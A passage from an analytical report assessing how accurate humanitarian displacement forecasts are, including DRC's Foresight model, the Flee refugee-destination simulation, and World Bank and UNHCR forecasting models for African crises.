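Percentage errors also understate how far forecasts fall short in the largest surges. In 2022, Foresight forecast that 0.94 million people from Ukraine would be displaced, and the actual figure was about 13.8 million. The forecast was nearly 13 million too low, but its error was 93 per cent, which adds only 0.4 percentage points to the average of 214 forecasts. A forecast of 200,000 displaced people in a country that had 100,000 would add slightly more, because its error would be 100 per cent.

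Neither the 2023 report nor Kjærum and Madsen's paper gives the error of a no-change forecast for the 26 countries. The only published comparison of this kind is in the pilot, which covers two countries. Nair and colleagues made the comparison more widely while choosing a model, and found the no-change forecast "very competitive" in several countries with long crises. Without the no-change error for all 26 countries, readers cannot tell whether an average error of 19 per cent is a large improvement on that forecast or no improvement.

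### Planners and their figures

A more practical comparison is with humanitarian response plans, which aid agencies in a country write together each year. Many of these plans include an expected number of displaced people. Kjærum and Madsen examined 140 plans and found that their figures were off by 22 per cent on average and too low in about 70 per cent of cases. Foresight had forecasts for 123 of the same cases.

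| | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Response plans | 23% | 17% |
| Foresight | 19% | 12% |

A reduction of four or five percentage points is worth having, especially if it costs little. Few other displacement models have been compared with the figures that aid agencies use. An earlier comparison also favoured Foresight, which was closer than the plans in 9 of the 13 countries that had numerical estimates. That result alone is weak evidence, since 13 coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 13 per cent of the time.

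The larger comparison favours the model in one important respect, because the planners wrote their figures before the year began, while most of Foresight's forecasts were probably hindcasts. Its developers could use complete data and knew the outcomes of the test years when they designed the system. The planners may have lacked these advantages, although they could have known about recent events that the annual statistics missed.

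The care taken over the estimates also varies between plans. Kjærum and Madsen explain that there is no consistent method, and that only some of the figures are based on a scenario or an expectation about the future. Beating a figure copied from last year's plan would be much less impressive than beating a considered judgement. Adding the error of a no-change forecast to the table as a third column would show whether Foresight was more accurate than the plans because its forecasts were good or because the plans' estimates were poor.

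UN planners seem to have predicted displacement in Myanmar in 2023 more accurately than Foresight did. Foresight forecast an increase of 350,000 displaced people that year, while the UN expected 1.4 million. Judging by UNHCR's later figures, the number of IDPs alone grew by about 2 million over the two years to the end of 2024. Foresight had forecast an increase of about 545,000 over the same two years for IDPs and refugees combined.

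### The Rohingya and Ukraine

Foresight's developers expect it to miss sudden surges. The model is designed to use national figures for income, governance and violence, which can remain fairly stable while an army attacks one region. The Rohingya lived mainly in one part of Myanmar, so the model's inputs would have changed little in 2017.

Better use of the available information might have helped more than a better model. According to an evaluation of UNICEF quoted by Kjærum and Madsen, further Rohingya arrivals in Bangladesh were predictable from their history, but the agency's March 2017 strategy had no plan for a new influx. Foresight would not have corrected that mistake, because it would also have predicted nothing exceptional.

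Neither the preliminary nor the final Foresight forecast for Ukraine in 2022 took the war into account, according to the Danish Refugee Council's public dataset *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023). The Council publishes preliminary forecasts early in the year and revises them once official displacement figures are available. Foresight uses indicators only from the country that people leave, so Russian troops on the border could not affect its forecast. Its data also stopped at the end of the previous year.

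More recent data would have solved only part of the problem. A boosted model cannot forecast far above the outcomes in its training data, and few countries in that data had ever had nearly 14 million displaced people. Researchers responded to the invasion with other models, many of which used daily data from social media or online searches.

Foresight's 2022 error for Somalia was of a different kind. It forecast 3.9 million displaced people, and the actual number was 4.7 million. More than a million of those people had left because of drought, which the model is not designed to forecast as a cause of displacement. Its best results that year included Mali, where it was off by less than 4 per cent, and Yemen, where it forecast 4.63 million and the actual number was 4.60 million.

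### Forecasts for the end of 2024

The annex of the 2023 report lists displacement forecasts for 26 countries at the end of 2023 and 2024. The report came out in March 2023, before the outcomes were known. The forecasts stayed close to the starting figures, and for 15 countries the forecast for 2023 differed from the estimated total for 2022 by less than 5 per cent. The largest expected rise was 23 per cent, in Libya. Foresight predicted declines in six countries.

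UNHCR's figures allow an estimate of the outcome at the end of 2024 for four countries. The figures leave out asylum seekers, so the totals in the last column are somewhat too low.

| | Estimate for end of 2022 | Forecast for end of 2024 | Approximate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 4.7 million | 4.8 million | 13.7 million |
| Ukraine | 13.8 million | 13.7 million | 8.8 million |
| Syria | 13.7 million | 14.0 million | 13.3 million |
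| Myanmar | 2.8 million | 3.3 million | more than 3.5 million |

War broke out in Sudan in April 2023, a month after publication. By the end of 2024, nine million more people were displaced than Foresight had forecast, and the no-change forecast was just as inaccurate.

For Ukraine, too, Foresight forecast almost no change over two years. It had missed the invasion and started from the exceptionally high total of 2022. The actual total was about 5 million lower than forecast. Part of the gap may come from the starting figure, because the Danish Refugee Council had to use provisional counts of people abroad.

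In Syria, the no-change forecast was slightly closer. Foresight improved on it only in Myanmar, where it forecast a rise, though the actual rise was much larger than expected. Four countries are too few for an average, and two of them had extreme changes. Still, the results fit those of the pilot, in which the model helped in Myanmar and made little difference in a more stable crisis.

For all 26 countries together, Foresight forecast a rise of 1.9 million displaced people in 2023, from about 95 million. In the following year's edition, the estimated 2023 total was 101 million, according to CSR.dk's *New Report*. If the two totals cover the same countries, displacement rose about three times as much as forecast. Foresight was still more accurate that year than the no-change forecast, because it predicted some increase.

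### The forecast for 2025

In March 2025, the Danish Refugee Council forecast that displacement would rise by 4.2 million in 2025 and 2.5 million in 2026. In a release published by DevelopmentAid (2025), the council described the combined rise as 6.7 million people being driven from their homes. The forecast covered 27 countries with 93 per cent of the world's displaced people. A year earlier, the Foresight forecast for 2025 had been an increase of 3.1 million.

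The world total instead fell by 5.4 million, to 117.8 million. The error is measured by adding the forecast rise to a starting figure, and several starting figures are reasonable. BSS's *Forcibly displaced to surge by 6.7 mn in 2025-2026* (2025) reports that the organisation used a total of 122.6 million. UNHCR's later figure for the end of 2024 works out at 123.2 million. The first two rows of the table use these totals and assume no change outside the 27 countries. The table then repeats the calculation for the 27 countries alone, assuming their share stayed at 93 per cent.

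| | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Foresight's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, figure used in the release | 122.6 million | 126.8 million | 117.8 million | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| World, UNHCR's later figure | 123.2 million | 127.4 million | 117.8 million | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| 27 countries, figure used in the release | 114.0 million | 118.2 million | 109.6 million | 7.9% | 4.1% |

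The error is about 8 per cent in every case. The 27 countries' share may have fallen, because some of the largest declines happened there. Even if the entire fall of 5.4 million had happened in those countries, the error would be just under 9 per cent.

Foresight's 8 per cent error for the world total is not comparable with its usual 19 per cent, which is an average over individual countries. In a world total, a forecast that is too high for one country can offset one that is too low for another. It is more informative to compare Foresight with the no-change forecast. Foresight's error was nearly twice as large, and it predicted a rise in a year when the total fell.

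The forecast was also wrong about several of the countries highlighted in the release, where displacement was expected to surge over the two years. In 2025, the number of Afghan refugees fell by 36 per cent, and the number of IDPs fell by 18 per cent in DR Congo and 25 per cent in Syria. In Myanmar, the number of IDPs rose by 3 per cent. The forecast could still prove right over the full two years, but displacement from Afghanistan and within DR Congo and Syria would have to rise enormously in the second year.

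#### How returns affected the result

Foresight forecasts the change in the total number of displaced people after returns, and its forecast of 4.2 million was far too high. The release's wording makes the forecast sound like a count of new displacements. As a count of those, it would have been far too low, because about 5.4 million people fled across borders in 2025 and conflict caused 32.3 million movements within countries.

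Returns account for a large part of the error. About 14.7 million people returned in 2025, 50 per cent more than in 2024, so the 2024 figure was about 9.8 million. If returns had stayed at the 2024 level and nothing else had changed, the world total at the end of 2025 would have been about 4.9 million higher, at 122.7 million. That would have closed roughly half of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, but the total would still have been slightly below its starting point.

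Many of the returns had causes that Foresight cannot detect. About 1.9 million Afghan refugees returned, most of them because Iran and Pakistan had changed their policies. Indicators for Afghanistan contain little information about a deadline set by Iran. The Syrian government fell three months before the Danish Refugee Council published its forecast. Planners who took this into account came close to the actual number of returns, but a model trained on annual data had few similar cases to learn from.

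The training period may have added to the problem. World displacement had risen every year for a decade. A model trained on such a period has many examples of crises that continue or get worse, and fewer of millions of people returning within a year. Foresight's forecasts were mostly too low up to 2022, but too high in 2025.

#### Sudan

Sudan accounted for nearly a third of the forecast increase. The Danish Refugee Council expected 2.1 million more displaced people by the end of 2026, on top of 12.6 million. That would bring the total to 14.7 million, a rise of 17 per cent over two years. The council's release did not give a separate figure for 2025.

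In the first of those years, the number of people displaced within Sudan fell from 11.6 million to 9.1 million. The number of Sudanese refugees rose by 35 per cent to 2.8 million, which implies about 2.1 million a year earlier. Together, the two groups fell from roughly 13.7 million to 11.9 million, or 13 per cent. These totals leave out asylum seekers and start from a higher figure than the forecast did, but neither difference could turn the fall into a rise of the expected size.

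The Danish Refugee Council's *Spreading violence in Sudan will drive new wave of displacements* describes the forecast as 2.1 million more people being forced to flee. On that reading, the forecast looks quite good. UNHCR estimates that about 492,000 people were newly displaced inside Sudan in 2025 and that 953,000 fled abroad, a total of about 1.4 million in one year, although some people may be in both groups.

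But 2.9 million IDPs and more than 650,000 refugees also went home, many of them to Khartoum after the army recaptured it, and to other areas where fighting had subsided. Foresight may have been roughly right about how many people would flee and badly wrong about how many would return. The published forecast gives only the net result, so nobody can tell. An agency would need both numbers, because a family that reaches Chad and a family that returns to a ruined house in Khartoum need different kinds of help in different places.

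Sudan's total would have to grow by 2.8 million in 2026 to reach 14.7 million by the end of the year. The number of IDPs had fallen by about another 200,000 by June 2026, when UNHCR published its annual report.

### The forecast of April 2026

The next edition, published in April 2026, forecasts 4.2 million more displaced people by the end of 2027, on top of 117.3 million, according to Arab News' *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2m by 2027, aid group warns* (2026). The starting figure was within half a per cent of UNHCR's later count. The previous edition forecast the same increase in a single year, so Foresight now forecasts much slower growth. The forecast growth is also more widely spread, with a quarter of it in Myanmar and Sudan, compared with about half in the 2025 edition.

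Foresight's data stopped at the end of 2025, and the Danish Refugee Council stated that the forecast excluded displacement from the war that began in the Middle East in late February 2026. By the end of March, an estimated 3.2 million people were temporarily displaced in Iran. UNHCR put the number of internally displaced people in Lebanon at about 1 million that spring. Together, these come to about 4.2 million people, which equals the worldwide increase Foresight forecasts over two years.

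The list of countries that accompanies the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) on Anticipation Hub does not include Iran or Lebanon, so later data alone would not have brought them into the forecast. Leaving them out is reasonable for a model of established crises, but it means the total can omit everyone displaced by a war in a country that had few displaced people before.

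The war also affects countries that Foresight does cover. By mid-May, about 549,800 Syrians and 678,500 Afghans had returned home in 2026, many because their host countries were becoming less safe. Such returns lower the displaced totals for Syria and Afghanistan, even though events in Lebanon or Iran caused them.

UNHCR estimates that the number of forcibly displaced people worldwide was about 117 to 118 million at the end of April 2026, the same as at the end of 2025 or slightly lower. Steady growth towards Foresight's figure for 2027 would have added about 0.7 million in those four months. But the world total includes countries that the forecast left out, such as Iran and Lebanon, so a fair test will have to compare the forecast with the outcome for each country it covers.

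## Burundi, the Central African Republic, Mali and South Sudan: simulating where refugees go

Foresight forecasts the number of displaced people from each country, but not where they go. Flee, a simulation program developed mainly at Brunel University London, takes the total number of refugees as input and estimates how they will divide among the camps across the border. *A generalized simulation development approach for predicting refugee destinations* (Suleimenova, Bell and Groen, 2017) tested it on the wars in Burundi, the Central African Republic and Mali. Later studies applied it to South Sudan and several other conflicts.

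Flee is an agent-based model, a simulation in which each agent represents a refugee and moves according to set rules. Its developers wrote the rules by hand rather than having the program learn them from past data, as a random forest does. Flee can therefore run on the first day of a war, before there is any data on arrivals.

### How the simulation works

The developers first draw a map of places joined by roads. They get the towns where battles were fought from ACLED, the camps from UNHCR, and the larger towns in between and the road distances from an online map. They then add the dates when camps opened and borders closed, taken from UNHCR reports.

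The program repeats four steps for each simulated day:

1. It adds as many agents as the rise in UNHCR's registered total that day, and places them in conflict zones in proportion to population. A town becomes a conflict zone on the day of its first battle and remains one until the end.
2. It decides which agents move. Agents in a conflict zone always leave. Those in an ordinary town have a 30 per cent chance of moving on, and those in a camp have a 0.1 per cent chance.
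3. Each moving agent takes a road at random, but some roads are more likely than others. A road's weight is the attractiveness of the place at its far end divided by its length in kilometres. Attractiveness is 2 for places abroad, 1 for towns in the country at war and 0.25 for conflict zones.
4. Agents who reach a place after less than 200 kilometres that day may move again.

Suppose that 1,000 people flee a town with two roads, each leading to a camp abroad.

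| | North camp | South camp |
|---|---|---|
| Length of road | 50 km | 150 km |
| Weight | 2 ÷ 50 = 0.040 | 2 ÷ 150 = 0.013 |
| Share of refugees | 75% | 25% |
| Simulated arrivals | 750 | 250 |
| Registered arrivals | 600 | 400 |

If there were an ordinary town halfway along the southern road, the same share of people would choose that road at first, because 1 ÷ 75 is also 0.013. But the 250 people who went south would stop in the town, and only 30 per cent would move on at each step. About one in nine of those who moved on would turn back towards the fighting, so the southern camp would fill much more slowly. Similarly, in the Burundi simulation, many towns lay on the way to Mahama camp in Rwanda, and too few agents reached it.

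The simulation also adds agents on the day that real refugees registered at a camp. Those refugees had already finished their journey, but the agents still have to travel, so the simulated camps hold too few people. To correct this, the developers multiply every camp's figure by the same number so that the total matches UNHCR's. If only 800 of 1,000 agents had arrived, they would multiply each figure by 1.25.

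Suleimenova and colleagues found no empirical evidence for the chances and attractiveness values, so they chose them by intuition. They avoided adjusting them to fit the three wars, because that could have made the rules less useful elsewhere. When they varied the values afterwards, most made little difference, but raising the chance of leaving an ordinary town reduced the error.

### The averaged relative difference

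Flee's developers measure its error by adding up the misses at all the camps and dividing by the total number of refugees:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{x} \left| n_{\text{sim},x,t} - n_{\text{data},x,t} \right|}{N_{\text{data},t}}$$

Here $n_{\text{sim},x,t}$ is the simulated number of refugees in camp $x$ on day $t$, $n_{\text{data},x,t}$ is the registered number, and $N_{\text{data},t}$ is the registered total. This error measure is called the averaged relative difference. In the example, the simulated count for each camp is off by 150, so the error is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3.

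Only 150 people, or 15 per cent, are in the wrong camp. The measure counts each of them twice, once as one person too many in the north and once as one too few in the south. An error of 0.5 therefore means that a quarter of refugees are in the wrong place, which the developers describe as predicting 75 per cent of destinations correctly.

In the example, dividing the 1,000 refugees equally between the two camps would be more accurate than the simulation, with an error of 0.2 and 90 per cent of the refugees in the right place.

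The example also assumes the total is right. If the user had expected 2,000 refugees, the same rules would have sent 1,500 north and 500 south, and the error would be 1.0 instead of 0.3. The 2017 scores leave out this kind of error because they use the registered total.

### Results for the first three wars

The simulations covered 396 days for Burundi from May 2015, 820 days for the Central African Republic from December 2013 and 300 days for Mali from February 2012. The number of registered refugees peaked at about 205,000, 424,000 and 90,000 respectively. After the first 12 days, the error stayed below 0.5 in all three cases, and it fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 towards the end.

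Suleimenova and colleagues compared Flee with three simple rules, each based on the first 7 or 30 days of registrations. The table shows Flee's average error divided by each rule's, so a figure below 1 means Flee was more accurate.

| Simple rule | Burundi | Central African Republic | Mali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stay as on day 7 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Numbers stay as on day 30 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
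| Growth continues as in first 7 days | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Growth continues as in first 30 days | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Camp shares stay as on day 7 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Camp shares stay as on day 30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Flee won every comparison, but the first four rows are unfair to the simple rules. Flee received the true total for every day of the war, while the simple rules used totals estimated from the first week or month. This extra information may explain much of Flee's lead in those rows.

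The last two rows are more useful, because the rule based on camp shares also used the true totals. Flee's error was roughly half the rule's in Mali, and the reduction was even larger in the Central African Republic. In Burundi, Flee's error was only 6 per cent lower than the rule's when the shares came from day 7, and 21 per cent lower when they came from day 30.

Even this rule was at a disadvantage, because two of Burundi's five camps opened about three months into the simulation. A rule that froze each camp's share on day 7 or day 30 could never assign refugees to them, whereas Flee's developers had entered the opening dates into the model. Updating the shares every month would have made the rule a much stronger baseline without requiring extra data. The developers calculated the total by adding up the registrations at each camp, so the current shares were already available.

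Camp capacities may have given Flee a further advantage. Ghorbani, Suleimenova and colleagues (2024), in *Flee 3*, explain that earlier tests set each camp's capacity to the highest number of refugees it held in the test data. The simulation therefore used part of the data it was meant to predict, which limited how far it could overfill a camp. When they raised the limit to 125 per cent of that number, the error rose by 0.05 on average. Even the looser limit depends on figures that nobody has at the start of a war.

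The errors for individual camps suggest that the simulation leaves out some of the causes of where refugees go. It sent too few people to Brazzaville and Niamey, perhaps because capital cities attract refugees for reasons other than distance. It also underestimated the number of refugees in Cameroon's East region by about 35,000 and overestimated the number in neighbouring Adamaoua by 23,000. An agency that used these estimates to stock the two regions would often have put supplies in the wrong part of Cameroon.

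### A simpler model of the same journeys

Huang and Unwin (2019), in *Markov Chain Models of Refugee Migration Data*, asked whether a model needs to simulate every refugee separately. A Markov chain is a model in which the chance of moving to each place depends only on the present state. If people in a town have a 25 per cent chance of being in a certain camp tomorrow, the model moves 250 of every 1,000 to that camp in one calculation.

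With $B(t)$ as the list of populations on day $t$ and $A(t)$ as the table of chances for every pair of places, the update is:

$$B(t+1) = A(t)\,B(t)$$

The researchers used Flee's data for Burundi, its probabilities that a refugee stays in each kind of place, and its correction to the total. They reduced the maximum daily journey from 200 to 120 kilometres, since most refugees travel on foot. They also tried maps with extra routes to represent minor roads, and one version in which long journeys to camps counted as medium ones. The table shows the averaged relative difference.

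| Model | All 396 days | Without the first 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Flee, original map | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Markov chain, original map | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Markov chain, extra routes | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Markov chain, extra routes and shorter journeys to camps | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The best Markov chain reduced Flee's error by about a quarter. But Flee was clearly better on the original map, so the improvement came from changing the map, not from replacing the agents. Huang and Unwin did not run Flee on their improved map, which might have helped it just as much. They report detailed errors only for Burundi. They say the fits for the Central African Republic and Mali were comparable to Flee's but give no figures, so the adjustments may suit Burundi's crisis better than others.

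The comparison still weakens the case for simulating individuals, at least for this task. Flee's agents affect each other only indirectly, for example by filling a camp, and the original version treated them as identical. A model that uses averages can therefore do most of what Flee does, and the researchers estimate that it needs about a hundredth of the calculations. Simulating individuals becomes more useful when people follow different rules, and the latest version of Flee can vary the rules by age, sex, religion or ethnicity. Ghorbani and colleagues could not test forecasts made with these varied rules because UNHCR's arrival data lacked the necessary breakdown.

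### When the conflict must be forecast too

The first tests used the recorded dates and places of battles, which a live forecast wouldn't have. Groen, Bell and colleagues (2019) noted that there was still no way to predict how a conflict would develop or how many people would flee each place. Their own attempt to predict a conflict's development relied largely on randomly generated conflicts.

*Using machine learning to forecast conflict events for use in forced migration models* (Xue, Schincariol and colleagues, 2025) replaced the recorded battles with forecasts from a random forest. The forest used terrain, population density, income and other local conditions, along with recent violence in the same place and elsewhere. The researchers trained it on the five years before each war and made two kinds of forecast. One predicted whether there would be conflict in each place on each day. The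 other predicted only when conflict would begin in each place and assumed it then continued, as the original Flee does.

More than 95 per cent of the cases were peaceful, so the researchers kept only about one in twenty of the peaceful ones for training. This made the random forest predict conflict more often and produce many false alarms.

In Burundi, the model caught roughly four in five conflict days, but only about one in seven of its warnings was right. In South Sudan, it caught 5.3 per cent of conflict days. It issued warnings for about 4.5 per cent of all cases, so the same number of random warnings would have caught almost as many.

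The next table shows the quality of the daily conflict forecasts alongside Flee's error under the newer of two sets of movement rules. The conflict score is the chance that the forest gives a randomly chosen conflict day a higher risk than a randomly chosen peaceful day. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect forecast would score 1.

| War | Horizon | Conflict score | Flee's error, recorded conflict | Flee's error, daily forecast | Flee's error, onset forecast |
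|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali 2012 | 300 days | about 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Burundi 2015 | 396 days | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| South Sudan 2013 | 604 days | about 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Central African Republic 2013 | 820 days | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

On average, Flee was no less accurate with forecast conflict than with recorded conflict. Its mean error was 0.38 with recorded conflict, 0.33 with the daily forecasts and 0.31 with the onset forecasts. The error rose only for the Central African Republic, by 25 per cent with the onset forecasts and 52 per cent with the daily ones. The researchers suggest that the long forecast horizon may explain this. The pattern was the same under the older movement rules.

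These results are suspiciously good. In Mali, replacing the recorded battles with the daily conflict forecast halved Flee's error, even though the forecast was about as good as guessing. A forecast with so little information about the war should not improve a model that uses conflict data correctly.

Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clear relation between the accuracy of the conflict forecasts and the change in Flee's error. They suggest that ACLED may have missed important events, that their way of turning its records into inputs may be too simple, or that UNHCR's counts may be incomplete.

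Another possibility is that the false alarms made up for a fault in Flee's rules. Agents always leave a conflict zone but often linger in an ordinary town, so predicting too much conflict makes them leave sooner. When the Mali simulation used recorded battles, it had too few people in the camps for most of the period. The 2017 tests had shown that making agents leave towns faster reduced the error.

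Running Flee with random conflict dates would help separate these explanations. If the error stayed low, the gain could not have come from predicting the war. The researchers compared the forest with random forecasts of conflict, but did not feed those forecasts into Flee. The study shows that Flee can run on forecast conflict, but does not reliably estimate how much accuracy Flee loses when the forecast is wrong. The method also cannot yet accurately estimate how many people a future conflict will displace.

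### Forecasts during the Tigray war

War broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, on 4 November 2020. That month, the charity Save the Children began working with the Flee team on forecasts of where people would go. *Facilitating simulation development for global challenge response and anticipation* (Groen, Suleimenova and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team delivered its first forecast on 18 December, more than six weeks into the war, and three more in 2021.

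Most of the delay came from drawing the map, writing plausible conflict scenarios and running the simulations. The team later automated much of this and cut the estimated time for building a forecast from 47 days to 14. They still consider this too slow and aim for about a week. Although Flee may need no training data, somebody has to prepare its map, and many refugees may have arrived by the time the map is ready.

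For the Tigray model in *An agent-based forced displacement simulation*, Suleimenova, Low and Groen (2022) lowered the maximum daily journey to 40 kilometres. They also included people displaced within Ethiopia and Eritrean refugees already living in Tigray, since both groups might cross into Sudan. Over the 146 days to 29 March 2021, the model's error was 0.45. The model put too few people in three of the four Sudanese camps and too many in the fourth, which had received only 700.

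This score measures how well the simulation matched past arrivals. The researchers also ran 18 scenarios for the next 100 days, varying the location and amount of fighting. They assumed that each day of conflict in any Tigrayan settlement would displace 10,000 people, a rule that was about 90 per cent accurate on average for November 2020.

That assumption largely determines the size of the forecast. The scenarios had 5, 10 or 15 conflict events, each lasting between 2 and 20 days. If the average event lasted 11 days, scenarios with 5 events would displace about 550,000 people and those with 15 about 1.65 million. An agency can use such scenarios to compare possible wars, but not to decide which one to prepare for.

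Neither paper compares the forecasts sent to Save the Children with later arrivals. Ghorbani and colleagues tested newer versions of Flee on Tigray and found errors of 0.36 to 0.40, but those tests were hindcasts and again used the known total.

Flee's developers do not appear to have published a forecast for the war that began in Sudan in April 2023. Flee users have to supply the total number of displaced people, and planners in Sudan had difficulty estimating it. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Displacement in Sudan worse than the worst case scenario*, the planners' worst case was more than 3 million people displaced within the country by October, but displacement had passed that level by the beginning of August. If the total were much too low, most destinations would be left short of supplies even if the model divided people among them perfectly.

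The latest version of Flee can use the amount of violence to generate the total number of displaced people, for example by having 1,000 people, or 1 per cent of those remaining, leave a town on each day of full-scale fighting there. Ghorbani and colleagues offer this as a rough rule and say that precise forecasts of the total are not Flee's main purpose, partly for ethical reasons. Other researchers simulate the decision to leave. Mehrab et al. do this in *A Generalizable Theory-Driven Agent-Based Framework to Study Conflict-Induced Forced Migration*, applying their model to Ukraine and Burundi.

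### Whether hand-set rules help in a new war

Groen and colleagues argue that machine learning needs past data, which may not exist when a war has just begun. Hand-set rules avoid this problem and can use what is known immediately, such as which road leads to the border and which crossing is closed. This is an advantage over Jetson's models, which needed years of data on Somali arrivals.

Choosing the rules is difficult. Ghorbani and colleagues tested four sets of rules on ten past conflicts in Africa and Asia, and the average errors were fairly close, between 0.38 and 0.45. The set with the lowest error has people moving unusually often and fast, but the researchers recommend a set with an average error of 0.39 because its travel speeds are more realistic. That choice is sensible, but it also means a low error is not good evidence that the rules describe how refugees behave.

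Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz had made this criticism of agent-based models in general. Different theories of behaviour can produce similar totals, and a model that reproduces the past may still fail to predict the future.

The best rules also vary from war to war. Letting agents consider places further away reduced the error for Burundi from 0.49 to 0.43, but raised it for Mali in 2012 from 0.33 to 0.62. Choosing the best set of rules for each conflict in hindsight would lower the average error to 0.32, but forecasters could not know which set that was at the start of a new war.

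Even without data from a new war, researchers could learn from other wars. They could estimate the effects of distance, borders and city size from nine of the ten conflicts, forecast the tenth, and repeat this until each had served as the test. If the learned values did no better than the hand-set ones, the case for Flee's approach would be much stronger. For the first day of a war, it would also be fair to compare Flee with rules that need no past data, such as splitting refugees equally among the camps or sending everyone to the nearest one. The tests on the ten conflicts did not include any simple rule.

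Flee may be more useful for exploring decisions than for forecasting arrivals. A planner can close a border or open a camp in the simulation and see where the agents go instead, which is hard to do with a model that only extrapolates from past arrivals. However, there is less evidence for these uses. In the simulation of the Central African Republic, camp populations in DR Congo stayed fairly stable while the border was closed, as they did in reality, but the model closed the border by removing the road from the map, so no new refugees could arrive. In Chad, the simulated camps were nearly full when the border closed, and agents began to move back and forth between them and a nearby city, causing swings in the camp populations that do not appear in the registrations.

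Recent work mostly tries to improve the inputs. *Studying the Effects of Climate Factors on Forced Migration Models*, by Jahani, Suleimanova and colleagues, adds rainfall and river levels to the routes in South Sudan. In *AI-enhanced agent-based modelling approach for forced displacement predictions*, Suleimenova, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose using AI to update data on roads, borders and conflict from news, social media and satellite images, but they have not yet tested the idea.

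Save the Children has also used Flee in Nigeria, where it combined the results with machine-learning models to produce regular forecasts. Comparing those forecasts with later arrivals would show how well the combined method works when nobody knows the total in advance.

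## Flight across African borders: Uganda's arrivals and UNHCR's risk models

Flee can divide refugees among camps only after someone estimates how many will cross the border. Three other models forecast these crossings. The World Bank built one for daily arrivals in Uganda. UNHCR built the other two, which rate the risk of flight. One covers small areas in 25 African countries, and the other covers nearly every country in the world.

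### Daily arrivals in Uganda

Uganda has a fund, the Displacement Crisis Response Mechanism, that pays for classrooms, health centres and water supplies in districts that receive many refugees. The Financial Protection Forum's *According to plan* reports that the fund's first payment, in 2021, was $1.2 million for two districts. The fund was designed to pay out after large numbers of refugees had arrived, when schools and clinics were already overcrowded. The government asked the World Bank whether a forecast could trigger payments earlier.

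The World Bank's *AI Powered Refugee Forecasting* describes a model that forecasts changes in daily arrivals to Uganda from DR Congo and South Sudan four to six months ahead. It uses UNHCR's daily counts from 2014 to 2023 and more than 90 inputs, which cover conflict, food prices, economic activity, climate, vegetation, buildings, and the language of news and social media. The Bank includes language because people may flee dangers they perceive as well as those that appear in statistics.

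The Bank reports an accuracy of over 80 per cent on data not used to train the model, but does not define accuracy or mention a comparison with a simple rule. If the figure means that forecasts missed by less than 20 per cent on average, that is excellent for daily arrivals. Since the model forecasts a change, the figure may instead mean that it correctly predicted whether arrivals would rise or fall over 80 per cent of the time, which is much easier to achieve.

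If arrivals varied at random around a steady level, a later day would be quieter 90 per cent of the time after a day busier than 90 per cent of days. After a typical day, a rise or a fall would be equally likely. Forecasting a fall after every busy day and a rise after every quiet one would be right 75 per cent of the time, without any information about the war or the harvest. Real arrivals are not random, so the figure for Uganda would differ, but an accuracy of 80 per cent might be only slightly better than this rule's.

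The Bank describes the test data only as unseen and doesn't say how the test days were chosen. Picking them at random, as in ordinary cross-validation, would make the test too easy.

*AI for Social Risk Forecasting and Explanation* (Mahony, Vemuru and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 70 to 74 per cent for a related World Bank model of population movement in the Horn of Africa. If these accuracies also measure direction, they are no better than the rule would achieve on random numbers. Mahony and Vemuru say in a blog post that the Bank plans to share more details of its models as it learns from using them.

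The fund can tolerate more false alarms than an agency that flies in tents, because a classroom built for refugees who never come is still useful in a crowded district. But the model forecasts arrivals by country of origin and the fund pays districts, so someone still has to estimate where the refugees will settle.

The model was still a prototype when the Ugandan government reviewed it and asked for a working version. The Joint Data Center's *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Modelling for Forced Displacement Preparedness* (2026) describes plans to update the data, publish bi-weekly forecasts on an online platform and train officials to use them. If the Bank keeps those forecasts, it will soon be able to test them against actual arrivals, and it could easily add an average of recent arrivals as a baseline.

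### From a refugee register to a map

The World Bank's model treats South Sudan as a single source of refugees. UNHCR's *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa* divides 25 countries in West, Central and East Africa into cells of half a degree, about 55 kilometres across. The model forecasts, one, three and six months ahead, how many people will leave each cell and register as refugees or asylum seekers abroad. The agency chose small cells because earlier research had found links between climate and conflict only at a fine scale.

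UNHCR's register records where each refugee came from, but often only roughly. Just a third of the records name a place below the district level. UNHCR's *Predicting forced displacement in the context of climate change* explains how the team turned them into a map:

1. It kept the records that gave at least a district and matched the place names to official boundaries, allowing for differences in spelling. It looked up names that still did not match in OpenStreetMap, a public map database.
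2. If all of a district's buildings lay in one cell, it assigned everyone from the district to that cell.
3. If a district covered several cells, it used satellite data to calculate the share of buildings in each. For example, if 70 per cent of the buildings were in the western cell, the starting assumption was that 70 per cent of the refugees came from there.
4. A program then adjusted these assignments using refugees from the same district whose cell was known. It gave similar records the same cell, and repeated this until the assignments settled.

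The program's assignments were 84.5 per cent accurate, or 92.9 per cent when combined with the records that the team could place directly. Most misplaced refugees are probably in a cell next to the right one. This error matters little to an agency that plans for a whole district, but more to a project looking for local effects of drought.

The map also leaves out most displacement. In these 25 countries, UNHCR registered 10.4 million people who had crossed a border between 2009 and 2024, while IDMC counted 89.1 million internal displacements. UNHCR left out internal displacement because the data were too infrequent and too coarse.

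### Nine zeros in ten

The data cover 189 months, from January 2010 to September 2025, for each of 6,221 cells. The count is zero in 90.5 per cent of these 1.18 million cell-months. Only 1,742 cells ever had a refugee on record. The others, many of them in the Sahara or the Congo Basin rainforest, account for about four-fifths of all the zeros.

Those zeros are easy to forecast, because hardly anyone lives in many of the cells. Even in cells with some recorded displacement, about two-thirds of the months are zeros. Some of those months were peaceful, but in others people may have fled within the country, crossed a border without registering, or given too vague a place of origin.

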